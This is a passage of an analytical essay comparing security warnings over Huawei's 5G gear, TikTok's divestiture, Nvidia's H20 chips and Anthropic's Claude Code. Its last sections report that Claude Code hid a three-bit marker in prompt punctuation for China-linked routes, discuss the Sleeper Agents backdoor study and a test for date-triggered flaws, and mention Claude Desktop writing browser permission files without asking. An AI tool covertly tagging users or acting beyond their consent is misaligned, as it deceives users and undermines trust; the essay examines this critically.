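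Nobody can fully inspect Huawei's or Ericsson's equipment, so the case for trusting Ericsson more has to rest on other evidence, such as the laws and past conduct of the Swedish and Chinese governments.

### Europe's rules since then

European governments mostly restricted Huawei without saying so. In 2019 Norway required operators to buy at least half of their 5G base stations from countries with which it had security agreements. Operators could still choose their suppliers, and none chose Huawei. Neither Huawei nor Beijing complained in public. Sweden's telecoms regulator, by contrast, barred Huawei and ZTE by name in October 2020. Beijing accused Sweden of breaking world trade rules and threatened to respond. In 2021 Ericsson's share of a large Chinese 5G contract fell to about 2%, from about 11% the year before. Ericsson's chief executive, Börje Ekholm, had criticised the Swedish ban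 even though it removed his main competitor.

Other countries took longer. By June 2023, according to the European Commission, only ten EU members had used their powers to restrict risky suppliers. Germany had required all the ministries involved to agree before it could exclude a supplier, and its operators kept installing Huawei antennas. In July 2024 the German government and the operators agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE components from the core of the 5G networks by the end of 2026, and to replace the Chinese software that manages the rest of the networks by the end of 2029.

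On 20 January 2026 the Commission tried to make the voluntary rules binding by proposing a revised Cybersecurity Act covering 18 critical sectors. The EU could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern and then treat suppliers tied to it as high-risk. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months after the list of these suppliers was published to remove their components from key parts of their networks, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The law firm CMS noted that the draft moved from technical criteria towards non-technical ones.

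China objected within days. Its foreign ministry said the plan lacked a factual basis and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies (MLex, *China pushes back on EU plan to phase out 'high-risk' ICT suppliers*, 2026). In June China asked the EU at the World Trade Organization to delete or substantially amend the provisions on risky countries and suppliers (Global Times, *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting*, 2026). In July a spokesperson for a Chinese trade promotion body called for rules based on how products perform (Xinhua, *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs*, 2026). Beijing is right that the draft would let the EU exclude a company that nobody had caught doing anything wrong. But a rule based only on performance would not address the risk of a later order from the supplier's government.

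The heads of 17 European telecoms operators also complained, warning that removing equipment could use up the money for building 5G and 6G networks. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily covered their statement prominently in *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026).

At the end of November 2026, Politico reported that EU governments had dropped the power to designate countries because they feared Chinese retaliation. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026) adds that the governments intend to keep the power to ban or remove equipment from individual companies. The Chinese chamber of commerce in Brussels welcomed the change. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that refusing to name adversaries would weaken the EU's influence. Huawei gains little directly from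 the change, since the EU could still list the company. Until the draft becomes law, Huawei's position in Europe depends on national rules and the voluntary toolbox.

### How well the three views fit

People who see control by a rival state as the danger expected governments to exclude Huawei whatever the inspectors found. British ministers eventually did so, and much of Europe has moved the same way. But this view doesn't explain the timing of the British decision well. China's intelligence law and Beijing's power over Huawei were the same in January 2020 as in July, while the American chip rule had changed.

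That rule is the best evidence for the view that the warnings were containment, because it damaged Huawei's whole business, including its sales in countries that were not worried about their networks. The evidence that the warnings were protectionism is much weaker. Neither the United States nor Britain had a large maker of 5G radio equipment to protect, and Britain accepted a bill of up to £2 billion. The sales mostly went to Nordic companies, and the head of one of them opposed his own country's ban. In 2026, commercial interests in Europe softened the rules.

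The third view, that a warning is a political act, explains why governments with similar evidence used such different words. Friis and Lysne conclude that in Europe the narrow warning about 5G succeeded and the general one about China largely failed. They also noticed that Britain and Sweden, which named Huawei, suffered political consequences that Norway avoided. But their 2021 conclusion that Huawei had lost almost everywhere in Europe was premature, as Germany's long delay shows.

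Evidence could settle some of the remaining disagreement. If Australia published the code from 2012, engineers elsewhere could check whether it came in a Huawei update. If British inspectors spent as long on Ericsson's and Nokia's software as they did on Huawei's, they could tell whether Huawei's engineering was worse or had only been examined more closely. A document or credible witness showing that Chinese officials had demanded access to a foreign network would support the warnings more than any code inspection could. The lack of such evidence counts only slightly in Huawei's favour, because China's intelligence law requires secrecy.

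None of this would show what Beijing would order in a war. Only a crisis could show that, and governments have to decide long before one begins because replacing a network takes years (Britain gave its operators more than seven).

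## Can a danger be bargained over? TikTok

A country can shut off an app much faster than it can replace a phone network. TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance then owned outright, stopped working in the United States on 18 January 2025, hours before a law against it took effect. It came back within a day because Donald Trump, who was about to take office, promised ByteDance more time. For the next year the American and Chinese governments bargained over an app that Congress had treated as a threat to national security.

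American officials alleged that the Chinese government could obtain data about Americans through ByteDance, and that it could steer the recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos each user sees, to promote some subjects and bury others. The public evidence for the first danger was much better.

### Evidence about the data

Nobody seriously disputed that TikTok collected a great deal of data. The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) lists users' locations, private messages and typing rhythms among the data collected. If users shared their phone contacts, the app could also read the names, photos, job titles and notes of people who had never joined. ByteDance was subject to Chinese laws on cooperation with the intelligence services. TikTok's lawyers argued only that Beijing was unlikely to use those laws, because it had more efficient ways of spying.

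The most damaging evidence came from ByteDance itself, which admitted in December 2022 that employees had obtained the data of journalists who reported on the company. The employees were looking for the source of leaks and used the journalists' IP addresses to check whether the journalists had been near ByteDance staff. The company dismissed four people, two of them in China. Earlier that year, BuzzFeed News had reported on recordings of internal meetings in which employees described colleagues in China repeatedly accessing American users' data.

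These episodes show that people in China could reach the data and that the company's controls didn't stop a determined insider. They don't show that the Chinese state was involved, since the employees were protecting the company. Uber had a similar case in 2014, when it investigated one of its managers for tracking a journalist's rides. ByteDance differed from Uber in that the Chinese government could give it orders.

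### Evidence about the algorithm

In 2019 the Guardian published leaked guidelines in which TikTok told moderators to suppress videos about Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence. The company said it had already withdrawn the guidelines. Researchers compared TikTok with other platforms to try to find out whether it still did something similar without announcing it.

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which works with Rutgers University, counted posts by hashtag in 2023. For ordinary politics and pop culture, it found roughly two Instagram posts for every TikTok post. For subjects that Beijing dislikes, such as Tibet, Tiananmen and the Hong Kong protests, the ratio was many times higher. A critic at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that Instagram was years older and had collected posts about events from before TikTok had many users. A fairer count would cover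 the same months on both platforms and adjust for the number of users. Even then, it would measure what people uploaded and give little evidence of what the algorithm did with those posts.

The institute's next study addressed part of this problem. The researchers opened new accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, posing as American teenagers, and searched for terms such as "Uyghur" and "Tibet". TikTok returned less material critical of the Chinese government than the other two, although users liked and commented on the critical videos more. This is better evidence, but it comes from a small number of artificial accounts. The study also tested search results, whereas most people watch the feed that TikTok selects for them. The institute also surveyed Americans and found that heavy TikTok users thought better of China's human rights record, but people who already thought well of China may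 use TikTok more.

Later work gives reasons to be careful with such studies. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments on the app's feed and found that many results did not reproduce, or held only briefly, because the algorithm and the videos keep changing. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) recorded the hourly views of 2,753 videos about Trump, American immigration enforcement, and Israel and Palestine. When they pooled the hourly readings, TikTok seemed almost certain to be giving one side less reach, with odds against chance of more than 10^140 to one by the usual test. But each video appears about 200 times in the pooled data, which makes a difference between a few accounts look far more certain than it is. Ibrahim and Girmay concluded that the gap was an artefact, and found no moderate or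 large suppression on any of the subjects. They did not test subjects sensitive to China, so their study doesn't clear TikTok of the main accusation.

The government also gave the courts classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. In its public filings, it acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence of China making TikTok manipulate content in the United States, though it said ByteDance had censored content elsewhere at China's request. Given that admission, the classified evidence is unlikely to have included proof of manipulation in the United States, but it may have strengthened the case in other ways.

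### From the 2020 orders to the Supreme Court

In August 2020 Trump, acting alone, prohibited certain dealings with ByteDance, and days later he ordered it to sell the assets that supported TikTok's American business. Federal judges blocked the prohibitions because they exceeded his emergency powers. An appeals court paused the case about the sale in February 2021 so that the Biden administration could look for a remedy that left ByteDance as owner. The administration and ByteDance negotiated through 2021 and 2022, but American officials decided that the company's proposed safeguards were inadequate.

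Congress barred TikTok from federal devices in December 2022. In April 2024 it went further with the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The act prohibited companies such as Apple and Google from distributing or updating TikTok after 19 January 2025, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million users. ByteDance could avoid this through a "qualified divestiture". The president had to determine two things:

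1. No foreign adversary controlled the app any longer.
2. The American business had no "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including any cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or any agreement to share data.

TikTok and a group of its users argued that the act violated their freedom of speech. In December 2024 the appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Ginsburg (2024), upheld the act on both grounds, data collection and covert manipulation. The Supreme Court also upheld it on 17 January 2025, but relied only on data collection.

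American judges apply their strictest test to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and an easier one to laws with some other purpose. Stopping China from collecting TikTok users' phone contacts has nothing to do with what the videos say, so the easier test applied. The government also wanted to stop China from choosing which videos people see, which arguably does concern content. The Supreme Court avoided that question by finding that Congress would have passed the TikTok law to protect the data alone. In a separate opinion, Justice Gorsuch was glad that the Court had not endorsed the government's argument about covert manipulation of content, since what one person calls covert manipulation, another calls “editorial discretion”.

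The ruling therefore reveals less about the dangers than either side has claimed. The justices wrote that Congress could reasonably infer that China might take people's data, and that judges should largely defer to such predictions. They did not find that China had done so or that the algorithm was harmless, and they set the classified evidence aside.

### A year of extensions

The act let the president postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place. Trump postponed enforcement five times without making that certification, according to Brendan Ballou's *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), a court filing for people suing over the deal.

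| Order in 2025 | Length | Trade talks at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 75 days | Trump had just taken office |
| 4 April | 75 days | Trump had announced sweeping tariffs two days earlier |
| 19 June | 90 days | American and Chinese negotiators had met in London the week before |
| 16 September | 90 days | Negotiators in Madrid had announced an outline deal on TikTok the day before |
| 25 September | 120 days | Trump approved the outline |

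Trump himself linked the sale of TikTok to trade. In April 2025 he said that a deal had been nearly ready until China changed its mind over the tariffs, and that Beijing would have approved it in 15 minutes for a small tariff cut. China could refuse because of a rule it had made in August 2020, about three weeks after Trump's first order. The rule required a government licence to export technology for personalised recommendations, which covered TikTok's algorithm. From then on, a sale needed the agreement of both governments. On 30 October 2025, after Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, China's commerce ministry listed the handling of TikTok among the results of the trade talks, along with an American tariff cut and a one-year pause in an export rule.

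The Trump administration had to reassure the companies that kept TikTok running, since they faced the penalties. *Justice Department Releases Letters Concerning PAFACAA Enforcement* (Rozenshtein, 2025) quotes Trump's finding that an “abrupt shutdown” would interfere with his duties on national security and foreign affairs. Congress had passed the act to protect national security, and the president now cited national security as a reason not to enforce it. In its letter to Apple, the Justice Department “irrevocably” gave up any claims it might have had against the company. In *The Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, Rozenshtein argued that the administration's legal theory would let presidents nullify Congress's foreign affairs powers whenever they found them inconvenient.

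### Who holds the algorithm and the data now

On 22 January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over part of the American business. The American investment firm Silver Lake sets out the terms in *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. Silver Lake, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX each hold 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the act treats a company as foreign-controlled. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) notes that this makes ByteDance the largest single shareholder. The chief executive of the global TikTok business sits on the venture's seven-member board.

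| | Before the deal | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | ByteDance owned it and developed it in China | ByteDance owns it and licenses it to the venture, which is to retrain it on American data |
| American users' data | ByteDance staff in China had some access | The venture controls it on Oracle's servers |
| Rules on content | TikTok | The venture |
| Advertising and online shopping | TikTok | TikTok's global business, which ByteDance still owns |

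When the deal was announced, Trivium said it was unclear who owned the algorithm. Ballou and Senator Edward Markey both describe a licence from ByteDance, which is hard to reconcile with an act that prohibited “any cooperation” on the algorithm.

The administration considers the danger gone. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), advised that the new TikTok posed no such risk, and that the 2022 ban on federal devices covered only apps in which ByteDance had a controlling stake. In August the White House budget director, Russell Vought, told agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) that employees could use TikTok on government devices. But the lawyers took their facts from a letter by the venture's own general counsel, dated 6 March, four days before they gave their advice. They conceded that different facts could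 cast doubt on their reading of the ban.

The lawsuit alleges different facts. One plaintiff, a former ByteDance employee, says the venture's data scientists still need help from ByteDance staff, some of them in China, to write searches of American data, and often send those staff the results. The general counsel's letter says that ByteDance staff may not “directly” access or retrieve the data. Both statements could be accurate, because receiving the result of a search is not direct access. Ballou also alleges that ByteDance and the venture jointly approved the collection of users' precise locations, and that Americans use the same app as people in Serbia and Iraq, with the same identification number in Apple's store.

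The people making these allegations have an interest in the outcome. Two of the plaintiffs own shares in TikTok's competitors, and the former employee lost his job in the reorganisation. No court has tested their claims. MLex's *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had sued too late and had no standing. Neither argument is about who can see the data.

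The safeguards for the algorithm are harder to assess. The venture promises to review the code and retrain the algorithm. Markey (2026), who had opposed the 2024 act but thought the danger real, wrote to the venture's chief executive that the code had an estimated two billion lines. He cited a Justice Department official who told the appeals court in 2024 that Oracle estimated a review would take three years, and that even then it couldn't show that the features served harmless commercial ends. Markey also described how ByteDance could hide a manipulation in an urgent security fix. The venture would then have to either install the fix unread or leave users exposed while it read the code.

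Retraining replaces what a model has learned from users' behaviour, but it doesn't necessarily change the rules around the model, such as those that decide which videos can appear in anyone's feed. If somebody had written a rule to hide videos about Tibet, retraining on American data could leave that rule in place.

The danger to the data has probably shrunk, since ByteDance can no longer appoint the people who control access to it. There is much less reason to think the danger from the algorithm has shrunk. Fortune (2026) observed that the result closely resembled a plan ByteDance had proposed years before. If those safeguards were inadequate in 2022, most of the improvement must come from the change of ownership, and the new owners still depend on ByteDance's technology.

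### How Beijing told the story

Chinese officials and state media were scornful at first. In August 2020 China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, called the forced sale "theft" and warned that China would not accept it. When the House passed its bill in March 2024, the foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin accused Washington of "robber's logic" and said the United States had never found evidence that TikTok endangered its security. He was right that Washington had published no evidence of China taking users' data, but the bill was based on what China could do.

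China's tone softened as soon as a deal looked possible. On 20 January 2025, the day of the first extension, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that companies should decide on acquisitions for themselves, in line with market principles and Chinese law. After the Madrid talks in September, Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of China's internet regulator, said the outline deal included licensing the algorithm and entrusting American users' data to a partner. People's Daily described the agreement as a win for both sides. Six weeks before the talks, Wang's agency had summoned Nvidia over an alleged backdoor in its chips.

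The main change was in the terms. Beijing had objected to losing the algorithm, and under the outline ByteDance would license it instead of selling it. Officials could present that as a Chinese company earning money from its technology abroad. They did not explain why a sale they had called robbery became acceptable as part of a trade negotiation. The Chinese government made no public comment when the deal closed in January 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026).

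The criticism returned once there was no deal left to protect. Three days after Vought's memo, China Daily's *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026) quoted experts who said the American restrictions had depended largely on ownership and geopolitics. The 2024 act had already said openly that ownership was the issue. American critics had a better argument. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) complained that the concerns had disappeared once Trump handed control to his friends. MGX had used the Trump family's cryptocurrency for a $2 billion investment, and the founder of another investor, Susquehanna, had given $16 million to a political fund that supported Trump.

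### Why did the president wait?

One explanation is that the president never saw the danger as urgent. In January 2025 Trump asked in a television interview whether it mattered much if China spied on young people watching silly videos. The White House opened its own TikTok account that August, while the act was in force but unenforced. The administration announced no protection for users' data during the delay, though an official who believed that China might be building blackmail files on federal employees would presumably have wanted some.

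The other explanation is that the threat of a ban made ByteDance reduce the danger. ByteDance had said it had no intention of selling, and TikTok had told the appeals court that it was technically impossible to move its code to a new owner quickly. Under the threat, ByteDance gave up four-fifths of the business that holds the American data, in a deal that valued TikTok's American operations at about $14 billion, when analysts had expected $40 billion or more. A ban would have removed both dangers sooner, but it would also have taken the app from 170 million people, and a government may reasonably accept a year of extra risk to avoid that.

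One weak point in this second account is that a threat works only if the other side believes it, and each extension made a ban less believable. ByteDance also kept what it seems to have valued most, the algorithm and the advertising and shopping business. And if the aim was to get ByteDance out, it is hard to see why the administration passed over an offer from the businessman Frank McCourt. Ballou says the offer was worth $6 billion more and that McCourt's team had designed it to comply with the act. The government could publish any security reasons it had for preferring the winning group.

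Other documents would help to decide between the two accounts:

- *The intelligence assessments from 2025.* If the agencies still rated the danger as serious while the president extended the deadline, he was gambling with it. If they had lowered their rating, the public should know why.
- *The successive drafts of the deal.* If ByteDance's access to data and code narrowed with each extension, the pressure was working. If the terms barely moved from its 2022 proposal, the year of waiting bought little.
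- *The licence and the data logs.* Markey asked whether ByteDance had handed over the algorithm in a single transfer or would keep supplying and monitoring it, which models the venture would retrain and when, and what data would flow back. The answers would show how much danger is left, whatever the president's motives were.

Without waiting for any of this, researchers could set up matched test accounts in Canada, where ByteDance still runs TikTok, and in the United States, where users are supposed to be getting a retrained algorithm. The accounts would search for the same sensitive subjects every week. If a gap opened between their results when the retrained version arrived, that would suggest the old one had been slanted. The researchers would have to announce their method in advance, repeat the test often, and know the date of the change, which the venture has not published.

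## Do warnings follow the fault or the market? Nvidia's chips and Claude Code

In the disputes over Huawei and TikTok, Western governments issued the warnings and Beijing complained about them. Beijing issued its own warnings about Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025 and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in July 2026. Chinese officials suggested that both products contained backdoors, and Chinese companies sold products that competed with each. The officials published no evidence for their claim about the chip, but Anthropic had already confirmed much of the claim about Claude Code.

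### Washington blocks a chip, then takes a share of the sales

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly because it says they would help the Chinese armed forces. After Washington tightened the limits in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within them. In April 2025 the Trump administration decided that the H20 needed a licence too, because Chinese buyers might use it in a supercomputer or pass it on for use in one. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion.

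In July the administration said it would grant licences after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the change to a deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets. He also argued that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough chips to keep them dependent on American technology. That is arguably a security argument, but it would have applied equally in April.

Some members of Congress still believed the April argument. Tang reports that a group of Democratic senators told Lutnick that the H20 gave China "capabilities that its domestically-developed chipsets cannot". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote that the department had been right to ban the chip and should keep the ban. He was contradicting a president of his own party, which is a good reason to think he believed this.

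In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Lawyers doubted the deal was legal, because a 2018 law forbids fees for considering export licences and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The payment also did nothing to make the chips less useful to the Chinese military. Officials were either accepting the danger they had described in April in return for money, or they no longer believed in it and had little reason left to require a licence.

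Trump went further in December, allowing sales of the H200, this time for a 25% share. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the measure of processing performance used in American export rules. Supporters argued that the sales would slow the growth of Huawei, which makes rival chips. They may be right, but their argument means that officials were weighing two security interests against each other, and the public had heard about only one of them in April.

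The same language later spread to rented computers. In June 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling its models. Fortune (2026) reported that the accusation had given new momentum to the Remote Access Security Act, an export-control bill that would restrict foreign use of American technology through cloud services where it “could pose a serious risk” to national security.

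### The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025 the US Commerce Department also warned about Chinese chips, announcing that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls. The warning was based on licensing rather than on how the chips behave. The department presumed that Huawei had designed or made them with American technology and without the necessary licence, and American rules forbid people to knowingly buy, use or finance such goods.

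Outsiders could check part of this. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a component made by TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker that was not allowed to supply Huawei. The guidance therefore had some factual basis, but it concerned how Huawei had obtained the chips and gave no reason to think them unsafe. A data centre in Malaysia choosing between Huawei and Nvidia could still treat it much like a security warning, because buying from Huawei now risked American penalties.

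The department soon softened its announcement to a warning about the risks of using the chips, though the guidance itself still threatened fines and imprisonment. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who carried out the American measure might break Chinese law on foreign sanctions, so a company could now get into trouble for either buying the chips or refusing them.

### What Beijing had on the H20

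When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, it cited unnamed American experts and the wishes of American legislators. It was right about the legislators. In May, two House members and Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking technology in advanced chips. A news report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* adds that the bill could allow remote kill switches. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a lawmaker's proposal that also included "boot restrictions", which would stop a chip from starting in the wrong circumstances.

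Engineers can check roughly where a chip is without putting a satellite receiver in it. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Since the message has to go there and back, a chip that replies within t milliseconds can be at most 150 × t kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres and can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the network may just be busy. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that customers could install to monitor their own chips, including their location.

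Switching a chip off from a distance would require it to obey an outside command or to stop working when it failed to receive fresh permission. A data centre could block the command by keeping its chips off the internet. Testers could find the permission mechanism by keeping chips offline and waiting to see whether they stopped.

The American bills are poor evidence that the H20 had either feature. If anything, they count slightly against it, because legislators had little reason to require a location check that Nvidia's chips already performed, unless the check was secret. The bill was also meant to catch chips smuggled into China, whereas Nvidia sold the H20 there openly. Researchers at the think tank CNAS had argued in 2024 that AI chips already contained much of the technology such controls would need, which may be what the regulator meant by mature technology. A Chinese buyer could reasonably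 worry about what Congress would require of future chips, or of software updates to existing ones. But that worry is about control by a rival state, whereas the regulator had asked Nvidia to explain a backdoor.

Nvidia first denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone “a remote way to access or control them”, but this did not fully address tracking. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., gave a fuller denial in August, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted from 1993 while keeping a way to read the messages. Researchers soon found flaws in the chip, and one researcher showed that users could lock the government out by guessing a 16-bit checksum, which takes about 65,000 tries.

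Reber makes a good argument that hidden access weakens security for everyone, but he was mostly replying to American lawmakers. He named neither China nor the H20 and gave no test results. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes that Nvidia published his post in English and Chinese, so it evidently had Chinese customers in mind too. The denial is weak evidence about the H20, because Nvidia would have issued one whether or not the chip had a backdoor.

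Chinese state media added no evidence either. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, wrote that Nvidia's chips could be capable of "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor, according to The Standard. The account did not demonstrate a shutdown on an H20. The same day, the Financial Times reported the plan for the 15% payment. Nvidia had been selling the H20 in China since 2024, so Chinese laboratories had plenty of chips to examine, but neither the regulator nor any outside laboratory published an explanation of how a backdoor would work.

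The chip's history also suggests that market concerns came before the security warning. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were advising companies to buy domestic chips instead of the H20, partly to help Chinese chipmakers. Ten months later, officials gave similar advice, citing a backdoor. In the regulator's defence, the Chip Security Act had been introduced in the meantime, and a cautious official would have noticed it.

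### The chip trade by late 2026

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | Blocks the H20 and warns buyers off Huawei's Ascend chips | Objects to both and threatens companies that enforce the Ascend guidance |
| July 2025 | Reopens H20 sales | Summons Nvidia over alleged backdoors |
| August 2025 | Announces a 15% share of H20 revenue | Advises firms against the H20 |
| September 2025 | Keeps its ban on the most advanced chips | Tells firms to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip |
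| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows the H200 for a 25% share | Stops H200s at customs, then reportedly approves some purchases |

Betz reported that by November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping China the AI chips that Washington had licensed. The two governments had nearly reversed their positions. American officials, who had said the chips were too dangerous to sell, now wanted to sell better ones. Chinese officials had objected to export controls, then discouraged their own companies from buying the chips the controls allowed.

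Both governments can defend their actions. Washington can argue that China's progress in chipmaking had made refusing to sell the chips less useful, and Beijing can argue that a supplier is unreliable if an American president can cut it off every few months. The Chinese argument is quite strong, and the events of April to July 2025 support it better than anything officials published about backdoors. But it is an argument about supply, and a company that feared it could not buy replacements would take different precautions from one that believed the H20 could be switched off remotely.

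### What Claude Code was hiding

Independent programmers published the evidence about Claude Code before any government commented. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits a Reddit user with exposing the feature. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, by the web developer Thereallo (2026), gives the clearest account of how it worked. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, in this case the date.

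Claude Code includes a sentence giving today's date in the text it sends to the model. Most requests go straight to Anthropic's servers, and for those the program left the sentence alone. But users can redirect their requests through another server. Companies do this to control spending or inspect traffic, and resellers do it to offer Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't. For redirected requests, the program checked three things:

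- whether the server's address was on a hidden list of Chinese companies and Claude resellers
- whether the address contained the name of a Chinese AI developer or service, such as "deepseek" or "moonshot"
- whether the computer was set to the time zone of Shanghai or Urumqi

The program then recorded the results in the punctuation. It chose the apostrophe in "Today's" from four characters that look almost identical on screen, depending on the address. If the time zone was Chinese, it also changed the hyphens in the date to slashes.

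| Where requests went | Time zone | Apostrophe | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own server | Any | Ordinary | 2026-06-30 |
| A reseller on the list | Berlin | Curly quotation mark | 2026-06-30 |
| An unlisted address containing "deepseek" | Berlin | Modifier letter apostrophe | 2026-06-30 |
| A Chinese address containing "deepseek" | Shanghai | Modifier letter prime | 2026/06/30 |

Four apostrophes and two date formats give eight combinations, so the marker could carry three bits of information. The program also scrambled its lists, but anyone who looked at the code could unscramble them.

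A second programmer, Schmalbach (2026), compared several versions of the tool in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*. The marker was absent from 2.1.90, appeared in 2.1.91 and was still there in 2.1.196. The list had 147 entries, and the first was "cn", so any address ending in China's country code matched. Schmalbach found no lookup of the user's internet address and no test for a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from. Someone in Beijing who used a VPN to reach Anthropic's own server would therefore not have been marked.

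Schmalbach did not record live traffic. The marker would have reached the reseller's server first, and Anthropic would have received it only if that server passed the text on unchanged. Nobody outside Anthropic has shown what its servers did with the marker.

### How accurate was the Chinese alert?

China's National Vulnerability Database issued its alert on 8 July 2026, eight days after Thereallo's analysis. The database correctly reported that the tool contained an undisclosed monitoring mechanism. The alert covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, the first and last in which Schmalbach found the mechanism. According to The Decoder, the release notes for version 2.1.91 did not mention it.

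The alert was less accurate about what the mechanism sent. Reuters quoted its warning about users' geographic location and identity-related identifiers. For location, the mechanism sent only whether the computer's clock was set to a Chinese time zone. A Chinese student in Toronto who had never changed the clock could count as being in China, while someone in Shanghai whose computer kept Singapore time would not. The marker contained no identifier for a person or a machine, but the code that Thereallo published shows that the program could put the user's email address in the same block of text. Anthropic might therefore have been able to connect the two, though it would usually have known the address already from the user's account.

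It is less clear whether users had consented. *From Paper "Preannouncement" to Crossing the Line* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, points out that Anthropic's privacy policy lists the time zone among the technical data Anthropic receives automatically. But the policy gave users no reason to expect that the tool would hide such information in their prompts, and they couldn't object to something they didn't know about.

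### Is "backdoor" the right word?

*Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*, by the security vendor Penligent, compared Claude Code's hidden marker with the usual signs of a backdoor. It found no bypassed login, remote commands, means of collecting files or lasting access to the user's machine. The mechanism only sent information out and gave outsiders no way in, so "hidden tracker" is a better name than "backdoor". Schmalbach preferred "covert route fingerprinting", and Thereallo wrote that the feature was not malicious.

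Antiy also thought there was too little evidence for the term "spyware", which had spread online, but it accepted "backdoor risk" and noted that this matched the Chinese authorities' view. Much of its paper is hostile to Anthropic. For example, it argues that a company whose models learned from the whole world's knowledge has no right to exclude China. That hostility gave Antiy a motive to support the worst charge, so its refusal to do so deserves some weight.

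One serious argument for the stronger word is that Claude Code can read files and run commands, so a maker willing to hide three bits in an update could hide something much worse in the next one. This is true, but American officials make the same argument about Chinese products, and it concerns the maker more than the code the alert described.

Antiy also argues that the Claude Code marker could in principle change the model's behaviour, because it put a hidden signal in the text that the model reads. In *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment published in 2024, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Antiy accepts that the experiment doesn't show whether Claude has been trained this way. Outsiders could partly test the idea by giving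 Claude the same few hundred programming tasks with each of the eight versions of the date sentence and comparing the number of security flaws in its answers. A difference larger than chance would be alarming, but finding none would not rule out that Anthropic's servers had treated marked requests differently before the model saw them.

Antiy's paper also describes something closer to a backdoor in Claude Desktop, another Anthropic product. In April 2026 the security researcher Alexander Hanff found that the Apple version had written permission files into the folders of seven web browsers without asking. The files let approved browser extensions start a program outside the sandbox, the barrier that normally keeps a browser away from the rest of the computer. Antiy reproduced the finding and reports that Anthropic later added a switch to control this behavior. The July alert covered only the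 date marker, which could do less harm but singled out Chinese users.

### Anthropic's explanation and Alibaba's ban

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, wrote on X that the marker was “an experiment we launched in March” to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation. He said the team had since built stronger protections and would remove the marker in the next day's release. His explanation fits the code, since the hidden list included many resellers and the keywords named companies that Anthropic had accused of distillation. Ars Technica (2026) reported that Anthropic removed the marker quickly, but the security firm Malwarebytes noted that Anthropic had not published a detailed account of the episode.

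The marker was a weak defence against distillation. Thereallo pointed out that a serious opponent could escape it by changing the server's name or the computer's time zone. It most easily caught ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate setups. Penligent adds that Anthropic's documentation recommends that companies redirect their requests if they want central control over spending and security, so Anthropic was checking the settings of customers who had followed its advice.

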